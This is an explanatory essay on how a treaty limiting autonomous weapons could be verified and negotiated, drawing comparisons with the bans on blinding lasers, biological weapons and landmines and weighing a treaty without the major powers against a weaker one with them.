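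Records of human decisions would help with such disputes. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that, for each attack, an army would store what the operator saw and when the operator approved the attack. The army would keep this file secret but publish a short code calculated from its contents. Any later change would produce a different code, so if another country complained, the army could open the file and prove that it had not been rewritten.

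Such a record can show that somebody approved an attack but not that they thought about it. An operator who approves a target every two seconds produces much the same record as a careful one, and a dishonest army could have software approve the attacks. The army could also keep some drones outside the scheme and deny owning them. The hardest case is a drone that loses its link before it finds a target, because there is no human decision on that attack to record. The treaty would have to ban such attacks, even though jamming gives armies a reason to use them.

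Limits on numbers suit big aircraft like Anduril's Fury, because a rival could watch the factory and airfields by satellite. Small drones are too numerous to track that way. A cap on all drones capable of autonomy would soon cover most drones with a camera and a decent computer, including civilian ones. It would be easier to accept a cap only on drones set up for autonomy, but counting them would require inspecting drones' software.

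Inspectors wouldn't need to examine every drone. If an army had secretly put autonomous software on 1,000 of its 100,000 drones, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 100 drones had the software, the chance would fall to 26%. Both figures assume that the army declares its whole fleet and leaves the software in place on the day of the visit. Governments would also resist showing foreigners the code, because anyone who knows how a drone recognises a tank can build a better decoy.

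A stronger approach would be to build the limit into the drone's hardware. A separate chip could release the weapon only on receiving a coded message from an operator, and inspectors could take sample drones apart to check for it. This limit would be much harder to remove quickly. But an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the link, so this would be one of the limits states would be most reluctant to accept, even though it is the easiest to verify.

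So far the best public evidence of autonomy has come from wreckage, as with Russia's Molniya drones. A state trying to hide a breach could encrypt or erase the targeting code and fit an unused antenna to suggest remote control. But hiding the breach across thousands of crashed drones would be difficult, so outsiders would probably notice widespread use eventually, though they would be much less likely to notice preparations.

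Governments could test how well the checks work before committing to a treaty. One team would hide autonomous software in part of a drone fleet, and another would look for it using records, inspections and wreckage. If the searchers found large violations within weeks but missed small ones, a treaty could still be worthwhile for countries that could survive a small violation.

### Lasers, germs and landmines

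Supporters of a ban often point to blinding lasers. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China.

Blinding lasers were not very useful. They need a clear line of sight, smoke weakens them, and an army that can aim a laser at a soldier can usually shoot instead. The ban on them also let armies keep using lasers to measure distances and disable sensors. It has no inspectors, but doctors can recognise laser burns on a retina, and a pattern of such injuries would have been hard to explain away. Autonomous weapons are far more useful and leave no comparable injury, so the success of the laser ban is weak evidence that a broad ban on autonomous weapons would work.

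The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Aguirre considers a good model, bans a whole class of weapons. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders doubted their military value. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, violated it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of civilian medicine. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise for years. Scientists who left the programme revealed much more from 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

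Of the three cases, germ warfare poses the most similar verification problem, because a vaccine plant can hide a weapons programme much as ordinary drone software can hide an autonomous mode. Ken Alibek, one of the scientists who left, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. An unverified ban can leave rivals as suspicious as before. However, most countries stayed out of biological weapons, and the stigma made it harder for those that cheated to use them openly. An army that can't use its autonomous drones openly gains less from having them, although drones are easier to pass off as legal than anthrax is.

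Landmines are the closest match to autonomous weapons in military usefulness. They are cheap, slow an invader, and need no soldier to watch them. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty banned anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join. Cheating is fairly easy to detect, since mines stay in the ground until they hurt someone or a clearance team digs them up.

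The Mine Ban Treaty still changed a great deal. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the United States has used almost none since 1991, although it never joined. But support weakened when the threat of invasion returned. In 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, left the treaty in 2025 and 2026.

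Autonomous weapons have the military value of mines, and violations of a ban on them would be nearly as easy to hide as a germ programme. That makes a general ban harder to achieve than any of these three. Narrower limits might be easier, but it has become harder to choose where to start. Aguirre proposed starting with small anti-personnel drones, and the war in Ukraine has since made small drones one of the main weapons of a major power.

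### A treaty without the powers or a weaker one with them

States that want a treaty could now negotiate one through the General Assembly or on their own, as they did with landmines, and neither Russia nor the United States could veto it. The treaty could ban autonomous attacks on people and require human control over other uses of autonomous weapons. Its members might also refuse to buy banned weapons, supply parts for them or let them pass through their territory.

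Such a treaty would do little directly to slow a race among major powers, because none of them would join it. Most of the likely suppliers would also stay out, including Israel, Turkey and South Korea if they kept to the positions that diplomats described in Geneva. If one country refused to sell, buyers could go to another, as with armed drones. Countries that feel threatened might stay out too. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, four of the five countries that left the landmine treaty, abstained from the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, as did Ukraine.

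The treaty would influence the powers mainly through stigma, which takes years to build and depends on voters and allies who care. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, found that 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty on AI weapons. Public opinion of that kind might restrain Britain or the United States but is much less likely to restrain Russia.

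A weaker agreement could include the major powers, which matter most to the race, but the landmine record suggests that it might not restrain them much. In 1996 CCW members agreed on milder rules, which Russia, China and the United States all accepted. The rules require anti-personnel mines to be detectable and those scattered from a distance to disarm themselves. Most mines remained legal, and Russia has since mined large parts of Ukraine.

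The powers are most likely to keep promises that serve their own interests even if the other side cheats a little. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent collisions and provocations between their warships, and they kept to them reasonably well because neither wanted an accidental war. A similar agreement for autonomous aircraft and boats could set minimum distances, require that the craft can be recalled and give commanders a direct line to each other. It would help prevent unintended clashes between the two sides' machines, and each side could see most breaches as they happened. It would not reduce the number of weapons or keep them from armed groups.

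States can pursue more than one of these approaches, since both sets of landmine rules are in force today. The argument for delaying a stronger treaty until 2028 is that Russia and the United States might accept something substantial in the meantime, but their conduct in Geneva gives little reason to hope so. Supporters could test this when the expert group meets in March and August 2027 by asking it to ban only weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict. Every army says it wants to avoid such weapons. If the major powers refuse even that ban, other states would lose little by negotiating without them.
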